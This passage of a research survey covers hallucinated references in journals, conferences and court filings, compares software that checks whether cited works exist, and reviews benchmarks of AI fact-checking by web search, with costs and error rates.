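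A third audit helps to decide between them. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) report an analysis in which *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, which sells citation-checking software, sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The sample was spread evenly across five large publishers and covered all subjects. The software ranked the publications by how many serious problems their references had and how closely those problems resembled the errors in 20,000 papers the company had generated with AI. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed that 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were genuine, and the other 13 were unclear.

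About 1.6 percent of publications in the *Nature* sample contained an invalid reference, compared with 0.2 percent for Topaz and colleagues in the same year. At the *Nature* rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025 would contain one. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference had risen by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The *Nature* rate is closer to their estimate than to Topaz and colleagues', although the sample isn't limited to biomedicine and the rate doesn't subtract errors that existed before language models. The *Nature* count is also incomplete, because nobody hand-checked a few hundred other publications that the software flagged. Topaz and colleagues' count is best treated as a minimum.

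### What the audits show about the cause

None of these audits proves that a language model invented any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues list two other possible causes, intentional misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of papers). People also produced untraceable references before ChatGPT. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a 2022 USENIX Security conference paper that cites an article called "Heimdallr" from the proceedings of a 2021 conference. The researchers searched the complete proceedings and found no such article.

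Zhao and colleagues have better evidence about the overall increase. arXiv fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more hallucinated citations (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. The timing fits less well, because researchers adopted language models for writing in early 2023 but the steepest rise in hallucinated citations began in mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later rise came from AI search and research assistants, which generate citations automatically. This is plausible, but their data can't show which tools researchers used.

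An author can also pick up an invented reference without using AI. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found one in Google Scholar, where anyone could have copied it. Language models are probably the main reason fabricated references have increased, but an editor who finds one doesn't know how it got there.

### Conference papers

Sakai and colleagues audited every paper from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on natural language processing. Many authors in this field build or study language models, so they should know the risk. The 17,842 papers contained about 740,000 references. A program selected the references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv and searched for their titles in several databases. It flagged a reference if no title in the databases was at least 90 percent similar to the cited title.

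This left 2,950 papers with at least one suspicious reference. The researchers checked them all by hand, stopping at the first fabrication in each, and confirmed fabrications in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Of these, 154 were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent meeting, and made up 3.7 percent of its papers. The other flagged papers were false alarms or too uncertain to count. A single suspicious reference was weak evidence, since only about 5 percent of papers with one contained a fabrication, compared with 77 percent of papers with four or more.

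Audits of other fields give similar results. *GhostCite* covers 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers on AI and computer security and finds invalid citations in 1.07 percent of the papers. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* reports 3 hallucinated references at the field's main symposium in 2025 and 17 in 2026, the latter spread across 2.3 percent of that year's papers. The researchers confirmed only 30 of 464 candidates across several meetings.

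The company GPTZero reported 100 hallucinated citations in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Fortune (2026) notes that NeurIPS had already accepted these papers, although in principle a single fabricated citation would be grounds for rejection. ICLR, another such conference, hired GPTZero to screen submissions. According to Naddaf and Quill, the company checked more than 700,000 citations from ICLR 2026 submissions with its software and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for people to review. The organisers rejected the manuscripts in which they found hallucinated references but declined to say how many.

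### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material, most often citations of cases that don't exist. It includes only decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on such material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90 percent of the decisions written that year. By October 10, 2026, the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data.

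Vaquill also analysed the American entries, of which 885 involve people who represented themselves and 587 involve lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. The database includes warnings as well as punishments. It records a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases, and where a court ordered a payment, the median was $3,000. In a typical smaller case from May 2026, a federal court in California fined a lawyer $1,000 over one fabricated case and required further legal training.

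These figures count only detected cases, so they don't measure how common fabricated citations are in court filings. Some of the growth may also come from judges looking harder. But courts have an advantage over journals. The opposing side can gain from exposing a false citation, so it has a reason to pay for the search, while a journal's readers rarely have anything comparable to gain.

### Who pays for the search

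Looking up one reference is quick, but finding a fabrication can take a long time when nearly all references are genuine. EMNLP 2025 published 4,167 papers with about 178,000 references. At one minute each, a person would need nearly 3,000 hours to check them all, or about 19 hours for each of the 154 affected papers that Sakai and colleagues found. Topaz and colleagues confirmed one fabrication per 24,000 references, so finding one at the same speed would take 400 hours. Software removes most of this work, but someone still has to review the false positives.

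Authors could do the checking most cheaply, since they are supposed to have read the works they cite. Many don't check. In a survey reported in *GhostCite*, 41.5 percent of researchers said they copy references in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists, without checking them. When a reference looks suspicious, 44.4 percent take no action. Inexperience may make the problem worse, because an author who doesn't know the literature is less likely to notice an odd title. Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cited hallucinated works on arXiv had 62 percent fewer earlier publications than comparable authors. (They counted the publications of each paper's last author.)

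Reviewers have less reason to check references. The median paper in Sakai and colleagues' audit has 39 references, and conference reviewers must judge several papers within a few weeks, often on unfamiliar topics. Fabrications are also hard to spot by reading. Naddaf and Quill show an AI-generated reference to a nonexistent article on single-session mental health treatment. The named authors are real, have published together and have used some of the same words in their titles. The DOI also begins as the journal's DOIs do.

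Sometimes someone with no responsibility for a paper notices a faulty citation in it. Google Scholar automatically notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference named the wrong journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. He reported the error in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March. One of the paper's authors said that ChatGPT had suggested the corrupted reference and that it was added inadvertently during drafting.

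Publishers can spread the cost of software over thousands of papers, and some now screen submissions. Grounded AI's chief executive says its tool flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers already catch many. He sells the tool, but an editor's experience also supports this conclusion. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses software to flag suspicious references and then checks them herself. Publishers face much less pressure to act after publication. When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98 percent of the affected papers.

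Penalties shift some of the work of checking citations back to authors by making it riskier to skip. Badalova and Mayr cite a 2026 *Nature* news report that researchers who use hallucinated references now face a ban from arXiv. They also report that the organisers of ACL 2026 found citations of non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers and issued a statement on "desk rejecting" such papers, which normally means rejecting them without peer review. In law, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new court rule requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

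Researchers disagree about how severe penalties should be. Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue in *The Lancet* that a paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, since its authors are responsible for all of it. Topaz prefers correcting a paper when one or two incidental references are false and retracting it when its conclusions depend on false references. Sakai and colleagues oppose punishing authors after acceptance, partly because bad references can come from databases, and would rather give authors tools to check their papers before submission.

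The case for giving authors such tools is strong, because one author can check 39 references far more easily than an organiser can check 178,000. But authors who ignore the tools will be caught only if someone else checks their references. At ACL 2026, the organisers found the fabricated citations when they checked the final versions, after reviewers had accepted the papers.

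## Tests of software that checks whether references exist

An author checking 39 references before submission can use the same free programs as an organiser checking 178,000 afterwards. The best of these programs find nearly all bad references but also flag many genuine ones.

### How a reference checker works

A checker reads the paper, usually a PDF, separates the references in its list, and splits each one into fields such as title, authors, journal and year. It then searches one or more bibliographic databases for the closest record, scores how well the fields match, and returns a status.

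The checker in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) bases 60 percent of a reference's score on the title, 25 percent on the authors and 15 percent on the journal. It labels a reference "verified" at 80 points or more, "partial" from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" below that. A reference with Hartmann's real title and journal but entirely wrong authors would get 60 + 0 + 15 = 75 points. An invented title that is 50 percent similar to Hartmann's, with the right authors and journal, would get 30 + 25 + 15 = 70. The checker would label both "partial", although only the first refers to a real article.

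Checkers commonly measure the similarity of two titles by counting the characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) ÷ (length of the longer title).

Swapping one eight-letter word for another in an 80-character title leaves it at least 0.9 similar to the original. A checker that accepts any similarity of 0.9 or higher would miss the swap.

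Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, presents a free web tool that searches live databases. It first asks Crossref, which covers more than 140 million works, for the three closest records. If the best one scores below 70 out of 100, or if any field disagrees, the tool also queries Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the author lists. When the title matches well but the authors don't, the score is

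title similarity − 0.5 × (100 − author similarity),

so a perfect title with half the authors right gets 75. The tool subtracts up to 20 points for each further problem, such as a name that looks invented, and adds up to 10 if several databases confirm the authors.

*HALLUCITECHECKER* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes HalluCiteChecker, a program that does less and runs on a laptop without an internet connection. A small neural network picks out the title of each reference, and the program looks for it in local copies of the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP, an index of computer science publications. The threshold for a match is 0.9, as in the team's conference audit. By default, the program ignores the other fields, because authors usually write titles in full but often abbreviate names and journals.

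### Local copies and live databases

Sakai and colleagues chose local databases partly for confidentiality, because a reviewer who uploads an unpublished manuscript to an outside service may break the conference's rules. Local lookups are also fast. On a MacBook Pro, HalluCiteChecker took about seven seconds per paper for 100 long conference papers, and reading the PDF took six of that. If a reference is disputed, the author and the organiser can check it against the same version of the database and get the same result.

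Querying online databases is slower and less dependable than searching a local copy. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn describe Hallucinator, a checker they built and ran as program chairs of two computer science conferences. Searches of their local copy of DBLP took 15 milliseconds on average, while some online databases severely limited the number of queries. OpenAlex was down on the day of a deadline. CheckIfExist waits 0.8 seconds between references to stay within query limits, which adds about half a minute for a typical paper.

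A local copy, however, lacks anything published after its last update, and a small one lacks whole fields. Hartmann's neurology article would probably be in none of HalluCiteChecker's three databases, so the program would flag it even if it were real. Users can install larger copies, such as the downloaded versions of Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Crossref that RefChecker accepts, but someone then has to store and update them.

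### A test of five tools

Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked the references by hand and judged 33 problematic and 71 genuine.

| Tool | Problematic references found (of 33) | Missed | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 |
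| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 |

RefChecker and CheckIfExist found almost all the faulty references but also flagged about half of the genuine ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged fewer genuine references but missed far more faulty ones. It compares only titles, so it can't detect a wrong author or DOI, which may explain some of its misses. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the ACL's format, which may be why it flagged three-quarters of the genuine references.

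The test is too small to rank the tools precisely. One document supplied 65 of the 104 references and 26 of the 33 problematic ones, so its layout and subject strongly influenced the results. Even if the 71 genuine references were a random sample, CheckIfExist's false-positive rate of 48 percent would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The "problematic" class also covers much more than fabrication. It includes mismatched authors and venues, DOIs that don't resolve and mistakes about whether a work has been published. A tool designed to ignore these errors would score badly on this test, and we can't tell from the results what share of outright fabrications each tool finds.

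It also matters which warnings count as flags, because an editor who treated every error message as a sign of fabrication would accuse many innocent authors. The sample output in Russinovich's *RefChecker* comes from a check of "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper that predates ChatGPT. The program processed 68 references and reported 55 errors, 16 warnings and 15 references that it could not verify. One error was that the paper cites "Minh-Thang Luong" where the database has "Thang Luong". RefChecker gives a separate verdict on whether a reference is likely to be fabricated, and for their conference audit Russinovich and colleagues counted only non-existent works and substantial author mismatches.

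### When fabrications are rare

A third of the references in the test were problematic. In published papers, the share of fabricated references is closer to 0.3 percent, roughly what Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv and PubMed Central. The following arithmetic assumes that CheckIfExist's rates from the test would hold for published papers.

Of 10,000 references, 30 would be fabricated and 9,970 genuine. The tool would find 28 of the fabrications (31/33 of them) and flag 4,774 of the genuine references (34/71), or about 170 for each fabrication found. In general,

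false positives per fabrication found = (genuine references per fabricated one) × (share of genuine ones flagged) ÷ (share of fabricated ones found).

Here that is 332 × 0.479 ÷ 0.939, or about 169. Without software, somebody would have to check 332 genuine references per fabrication, so CheckIfExist would only halve the work. The remaining references would also take longer to check, because they are the ones the databases didn't readily confirm.

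A tool that found every fabrication but still flagged 48 percent of genuine references would only reduce the number of false positives per fabrication found to 159. HalluCiteChecker flags far fewer genuine references than CheckIfExist, but it also produces about 170 false positives per fabrication found, because it finds fewer fabrications. To get that number down to one, a checker would have to flag no more than about 0.3 percent of genuine references.

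### Adding a second pass

A second automated check of the flagged references can remove many false positives. *Testing Our Foundations* searched Semantic Scholar for the titles of 904 references that appeared to cite computing education venues but had not been automatically linked to a publication. The search found a match for all but 239, which cleared 74 percent. If a second check cleared the same share of CheckIfExist's 170 false positives and no fabrications, about 45 false positives would remain. That check would need a source other than Semantic Scholar, which CheckIfExist already queries.

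In its second pass, RefChecker uses a language model with web search to find a page devoted to the cited work. A mention in another paper's reference list does not count. The program then compares the title, authors and year on that page with the reference. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one conference-wide scan at about $0.04 per paper. This is cheap, but RefChecker flagged 36 of the 71 genuine references in Badalova and Mayr's test.

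*CiteAudit* describes a system with more stages. One model reads the PDF and extracts the references. The system accepts any that closely match a reference it has already verified, and searches Google for the rest. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, compares each of these with the pages found. The system runs slower searches of Google Scholar, publishers' pages and DOI records only if this comparison fails.

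CiteAudit tested its system on 2,889 genuine references and 467 bad ones that occurred naturally in scholarly manuscripts. The system found 444 of the bad references (95 percent) and flagged 149 of the genuine ones (5 percent). At these rates, if 0.3 percent of references were fabricated, it would flag 18 genuine references for each fabrication it found, about a tenth of CheckIfExist's number.

This comparison probably makes CiteAudit look better than it is, because its developers ran the test. They also labelled the references and dropped any they could not agree on, which were likely the hardest cases. The results have changed between versions of the paper. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that in an earlier version, CiteAudit found all 467 bad references, flagged only 100 genuine ones and took 2.3 seconds to check ten references.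 In the May 2026 version, it takes 11.2 seconds. The team lists a price of $0.50 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $3 per million of output, but gives no cost per reference, and the price excludes the hardware that reads the PDFs.

The same paper shows how tests on artificial data can mislead. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, flagged none of 3,586 genuine references in a test set where the team had made the bad references by altering real ones. On the real-world set it flagged 1,379 of 2,889, or 48 percent. The team attributes the difficulty of that set to ambiguous and incomplete references in actual manuscripts. They also found that commercial models don't reliably search even when told to.

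### The human share of the cost

At CiteAudit's false-positive rate, a paper with 39 references would get two false flags. Assuming a reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends three minutes on each flag, the review would cost $6 per paper, 150 times what Russinovich and colleagues paid for their automated scan.

Organisers can save time by starting with the papers that have the most flags. In the conference audit by Sakai and colleagues, 168 of the 2,950 flagged papers had three or more suspicious references, and 96 of those contained a fabrication. Reviewing only these 168, about 6 percent of the flagged papers, would have found a third of the 295 papers with fabrications. The other two-thirds had only one or two suspicious references, as did most of the flagged papers without fabrications.

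### Why checkers flag genuine references

Many false positives arise when a program extracts references from a PDF. It has to work out where the author names end and the title begins, in dozens of citation styles, with words hyphenated across lines. Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, makes a similar point in Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) and adds that references often lack DOIs. Stringhini and Blackburn tried existing extraction tools, found none reliable, and wrote their own rules for 20 formats. New exceptions kept appearing, so they now collect recent arXiv papers daily and compare the extracted titles with those in the authors' source files.

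Extraction software can also miss references. Sakai and colleagues found that GROBID, a widely used extraction program, sometimes returned only about 10 of a paper's 50 references when the list ran over several pages. The other 40 would then go unchecked, so any that didn't exist would not be caught. Better software can fix most of these problems, and a publisher can avoid them all by asking authors for the reference file instead of the PDF.

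A second group of false positives comes from database records that omit the subtitle, list surnames first or give the year of the preprint. CheckIfExist may be especially sensitive to gaps in the databases, because its published pseudocode treats an author as a suspected fabrication unless all three databases list that person. Taken literally, this rule would make every author of a genuine article suspect whenever one database lacked the article.

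More tolerant matching helps, and CiteAudit's rules allow initials, shortened author lists and a two-year gap between preprint and publication. But tolerance also lets through more references with altered details, so the developer has to decide which errors matter. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) separates exact references, real works with wrong details, and references that match no real work, instead of giving a single yes-or-no verdict. Its checker chose the right label for 88.9 percent of the physics references in its test. The genuine references in the benchmark were all to works the researchers could retrieve, and 85 percent of all the references led to arXiv, so the test shows little about how the checker handles works that are hard to find.

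Those works are the third cause. Stringhini and Blackburn often could not find technical reports in any database, and some publishers' articles in law and the social sciences were also missing from all of them. Better parsing or matching can't find a record that doesn't exist. A web search may find the work itself. Hallucinator marks such a reference as "found on the Web", which its developers consider weaker confirmation than a database record. Works behind paywalls or in other languages can be even harder to find.

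Stringhini and Blackburn consider Google Scholar by far the most comprehensive index, but it blocks automated queries. Hallucinator therefore puts a Google Scholar link next to each suspicious reference, and a person has to click on it.

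## Experiments in checking short factual claims by web search

A program can confirm that a reference exists by finding one matching record, but to check whether a singer was born in Lagos, it has to find a page that covers the point, read it and decide whether the page settles the matter. Researchers have built several programs that check short factual claims this way, often for less than a cent per claim.

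Many of them build on an idea from 2023. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three commercial AI systems to write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Freelancers split each biography into atomic claims, and other freelancers looked up each claim in the English Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is

(atomic claims that Wikipedia supports) ÷ (all atomic claims in the biography),

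averaged over the biographies it wrote. ChatGPT scored 58 percent, with a range from about 80 percent for well-known people down to 16 percent for obscure ones. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, still scored only 71.5 percent.

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of plain facts that Wikipedia covers well. In their scoring, they assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They say the score is unsuitable for debatable claims.

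Even on biographies, a claim marked "not supported" may still be true. The researchers examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. Seven were of a kind, such as claims about an actor's donations to charity, that often failed only because Wikipedia didn't mention them, though it probably would have if they were true. In three others, the freelancers had made a mistake.

The freelancers cost $4 per biography, or 10 to 15 cents per claim, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false. For each of the three systems, the best variant came within two percentage points of the freelancers' score. But wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out, so the scores can be close even when many verdicts are wrong. A program that tossed a coin for every claim would give the oldest system, InstructGPT,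 a score of 50 percent, only 7.5 points from its actual 42.5. The automated score is useful for ranking AI systems, but it is much weaker evidence that any one verdict is right.

### SAFE and the comparison with crowd workers

SAFE, published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. Suppose a model answers a question about Marie Curie with "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics." SAFE has a language model split the answer into two claims and make each one self-contained, so "She" in the second becomes "Marie Curie". It also drops any claim that is irrelevant to the question.

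The model then writes a search query, such as "Marie Curie 1911 Nobel Prize", and uses the results to write the next query. The first results would show that her 1911 prize was in chemistry. A second query, "1911 Nobel Prize in Physics winner", would show that Wilhelm Wien won the physics prize that year. After a fixed number of searches, the model labels the claim based on all the results. It would label the birthplace "supported" and the physics prize "not supported".

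SAFE's labels matched those of the FActScore freelancers on 72 percent of about 16,000 claims. The SAFE researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. SAFE cost $0.19 per response, or roughly half a cent per claim, compared with $4.00 per response for the freelancers.

They described this performance as "superhuman", but crowd workers are a weak standard for that claim. The workers earned $15 to $25 an hour and had to check dozens of claims per biography. They were also supposed to use only Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, which may be why it won some of the disagreements. A comparison with professional fact-checkers who had the same access to the web would be much more informative.

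SAFE's error rate is also uncertain. SAFE and the freelancers disagreed on 28 percent of claims. If the 100 disagreements were typical, SAFE was wrong in 24 percent of all disagreements, or about 7 percent of all claims. The error rate would be higher if SAFE and the freelancers also made some of the same mistakes.

SAFE labels a claim "supported" when Google Search results support it. The researchers don't claim that this makes it true everywhere and for everyone, and they acknowledge that Google may find little about some facts, particularly in expert fields such as law and medicine.

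### Saving money by stopping early

SAFE runs the same number of searches for "Paris is in France" as for an obscure footballer's transfer fee. In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), the number varies because the model either gives a verdict or writes another query at each step. It can give a verdict without searching if it is confident, and it must give one when it reaches a maximum number of searches.

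Stopping early saves money on both searches and model use, because each search's results lengthen the text that the model must read at the next step. Xie and colleagues compared FIRE with three other checkers on 559 claims, running all four on GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model. On average, FIRE cut model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5.

SAFE was the cheapest of the three rivals, so the savings against it are smaller:

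| Checker (with GPT-4o-mini) | Model cost | Search cost | Searches per claim | Time for 559 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | $0.43 | $2.93 | about 5 | 4.25 hours |
| FIRE | $0.14 | $0.20 | about 0.3 | 1.25 hours |

(The number of searches per claim is calculated from the price of about a tenth of a cent per search.) FIRE costs about 0.06 cents per claim in total, a tenth of what SAFE costs. A more expensive model would have eliminated this saving for little gain in accuracy. In a separate test on 631 claims, OpenAI's o1-preview cost 766 times as much to run as GPT-4o-mini and gave only slightly better verdicts.

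Xie and colleagues report that FIRE was about as accurate overall as the other methods, but it missed more false claims on FacTool-QA, which seems to contain the rarest knowledge of the three datasets. With GPT-4o-mini, SAFE caught 79 percent of the false claims in FacTool-QA and FIRE caught 59 percent. The dataset has only 56 false claims, so the difference is about 11 claims.

A version of FIRE that could not search performed nearly as well as the full version. Xie and colleagues infer that two of the datasets rely largely on common knowledge. This explains why FIRE can safely skip most searches on these tests, but a model that checks a claim from memory has not consulted a source. If the same model wrote the claim, whatever led it to write something false may also lead it to approve the claim. Of 135 errors the researchers examined, 16 came from false information in the model's memory.

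The mix of true and false claims also makes the results look better than they otherwise would. The BingCheck dataset originally had 3,581 true claims and 42 false ones, but Xie and colleagues kept only 100 of the true ones to make the test more balanced. On this sample, FIRE with GPT-4o-mini found 67 percent of the false claims and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the true ones. At the same rates, it would find 28 false claims in the original dataset and flag about 320 true ones, or about 11 false positives for each false claim found. Reference checkers have the same problem when errors are rare.

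### When more searching helps

*SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) checks short answers to questions and, unlike FIRE, always searches three times. In each round, a language model writes a query, summarises the top three results, and notes whether they support the answer and what is still missing. The next query looks for the missing information. For example, when a model answered that Erica Campbell sang the theme song of the sitcom *Half & Half*, judges without search accepted the answer, but SAGE found sources that named Melonie Daniels and rejected it.

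Badshah and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge its own answers to questions from the datasets AmbigQA, whose questions are often ambiguous, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several documents. They compared its judgments with the majority vote of three graduate researchers, who could see the reference answers. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

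| Method | Kappa on AmbigQA | Kappa on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search, results passed straight to the judge | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One round of SAGE | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds of SAGE | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single plain search produced at least half of the improvement. Three rounds of searching cost about 0.43 cents per answer and took 27 seconds, nearly all of that spent waiting for the language model. A fourth round made the verdicts worse, apparently because the extra results were redundant or off topic.

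This seems to conflict with FIRE, where forcing the model to search at least once nearly doubled search costs and did not improve accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the questions differed. Common knowledge needs no search, but an ambiguous question may need a second query to find what the first one missed. A developer choosing between FIRE and SAGE would therefore want to know what kind of claims the checker will face. Badshah and colleagues suggest that SAGE should learn to stop early on easy answers.

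SAGE also depends on its search engine. When the researchers replaced Serper, which supplies Google results, with Tavily, kappa on AmbigQA fell from 0.91 to 0.70. SAGE also does not assess how credible its sources are, so it cannot discount an outdated claim that several pages repeat. Better search would not resolve all of SAGE's disagreements with the human majority, though. In a sample of 100, the most common cause, with 32 cases, was that SAGE misread accurate evidence. Incomplete evidence accounted for 15.

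### Claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated

Most political claims are harder to check than trivia questions. AVeriTeC, a dataset with a regular competition, uses claims that professional fact-checkers have already investigated. It labels each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". For example, a congressman said in 2020 that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The correct label is "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking" because emissions fell between 2007 and 2017 but rose in 2018.

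In the 2024 competition, most teams relied on large commercial models. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, explain that this made the systems expensive and their results hard to reproduce, and that fact-checking organisations often cite cost when deciding whether to adopt a tool. For 2025, the organisers therefore required each system to run on a single graphics processor with 23 GB of memory, use only models that anyone can download, and average no more than a minute per claim. Systems had to search a prepared collection for each claim, averaging about 600 readable web documents, and could not call an outside search engine.

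Seven teams entered, and six beat the organisers' baseline. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich, 2025) describes the winning system, which scored 33.17 percent. The score can be lower than the share of correct verdicts, because a verdict earns a point only if the system also retrieves adequate evidence. A separate language model judges that evidence by comparing it with what human annotators collected. About 72 percent of the test claims were false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would get about 72 percent of the verdicts right but score zero, because it would have no evidence. A system can also lose the point for a correct verdict if it supports it with facts that the annotators didn't use.

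The score can't be compared with those of 2024 either. *HerO at AVeriTeC* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes that year's runner-up, which scored 57 percent, but on different claims, with a different measure of evidence and no such limits on hardware.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the difficulty of finding evidence from the difficulty of judging it. They had a small model with 9 billion parameters check 100 AVeriTeC claims and 193 claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two datasets built on Wikipedia. The model checked each claim twice, once against a small store of evidence selected by annotators and once against the full collection. The full collection was all of Wikipedia, in 20.8 million passages, for the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims, and each claim's archived web pages for AVeriTeC.

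| Dataset | Accuracy with selected evidence | Accuracy with full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81% | 62% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74% | 57% |
| AVeriTeC | 65% | 36% |

On FEVER, the model did almost as well as before on claims that Wikipedia could settle. Nearly all the drop in accuracy came from claims for which the right answer was "not enough information". With the selected evidence, the model got 24 of these 34 claims right, often because the store held nothing on the subject. With all of Wikipedia available, it got only 6 right, because it found pages on the subject and usually gave a firm verdict even though they didn't settle the claim. On AVeriTeC, the model more often lacked the evidence it needed. Annotators had cited web pages for 99 claims. The collection held all the cited pages for only 39 of those claims, and the basic search gave the model the full set for just 6.

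A version that let the model choose its own searches used about 8 to 11 model calls per claim, compared with about one for the basic version, but brought no reliable gain. The study is too small to rule out a modest gain. Repeating the basic version changed 32 of its 293 verdicts, even though the model received the same input for all but one claim. A larger model might also make better use of extra searches.

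### Machine-written news

All these tests start from claims that somebody has already investigated. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, used material closer to what a reader might meet online. They had two language models, GPT-4o and GLM, write roughly 90 news stories from prompts that contained errors. Some events were impossible, such as the late Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers. Others were unlikely, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts, or had happened at a different time or place. The researchers extracted 1,337 atomic claims by hand, made each one self-contained and searched the web themselves to determine the correct verdicts.

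They then asked GPT-4o to check the 697 claims from its own stories, first from memory and then with up to five Google results for each claim.

| GPT-4o's verdict | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 71% |
| Wrong | 4.7% | 13% |
| No verdict | 45% | 16% |

Search made the model give a verdict much more often, but the share of its verdicts that were wrong rose from 9 to 16 percent. Yao and colleagues attribute 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that found nothing. Which setting is better depends on what the user does with claims marked "no verdict". An editor who passes those claims to a person might prefer the model without search, since the editor would get fewer wrong verdicts, though the person would have more claims to check.

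Search improved GPT-4o's verdicts overall but made them worse on true claims. The share of correct verdicts rose from 39 to 72 percent on false claims and fell from 87 to about 67 percent on true ones, possibly because the model treats missing evidence as a sign that a claim is false. Google returned nothing for 114 claims, and GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. Those verdicts were usually right, but 76 percent of all the claims in the test were false, so a program that called every claim false would have been right more often than GPT-4o with search. On a website where most statements are true, a model that treated missing evidence this way would flag many true statements as false.

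Local news was the hardest to check. When GPT-4o checked its own stories from memory, it failed on 80 percent of the claims from local stories and 39 percent of those from national ones. (A failure means a wrong verdict, no verdict, or a correct verdict for the wrong reason.) It also did worse on events, such as where a tennis final took place, than on lasting facts, such as a player's nationality. Yao and colleagues think this is because national news and lasting facts appear more often in the training text. They report these comparisons only for the tests without search, so it isn't clear how much search would narrow the gaps. Search probably wouldn't close them, because little is published online about small local events, such as a free party in a Boston suburb, and newspapers don't report non-events, such as a volcano not erupting.

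### What the benchmarks select for

Researchers need to know the right answers to build a test, so their tests tend to exclude claims whose answers are hard to find. FActScore covers only people with Wikipedia pages. SAGE's questions all come with reference answers. Xie and colleagues removed the claims labelled "not supported" from two of their datasets because they wanted clear-cut cases.

AVeriTeC is the most realistic of the competitions, but its selection is strict too. Every claim has a published fact-check behind it. Annotators wrote down the evidence and a verdict, and another annotator who saw only the claim and the evidence had to reach the same verdict. If two rounds of this failed to produce agreement, the organisers discarded the claim. They also put the annotators' source documents into the collection that the systems searched. (The rule that documents must predate the claim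 should keep out the original fact-check, though leaked fact-checks have spoiled other datasets.)

These choices are reasonable, because a benchmark needs known answers to score against. But they mean that the prices and accuracy rates above apply to claims that someone has already settled and whose answers a search can find. A program may check a claim about last night's council meeting just as quickly and for the same fraction of a cent, but these benchmarks give little idea of how often it would be right.

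## Measurements of which sources a search can reach

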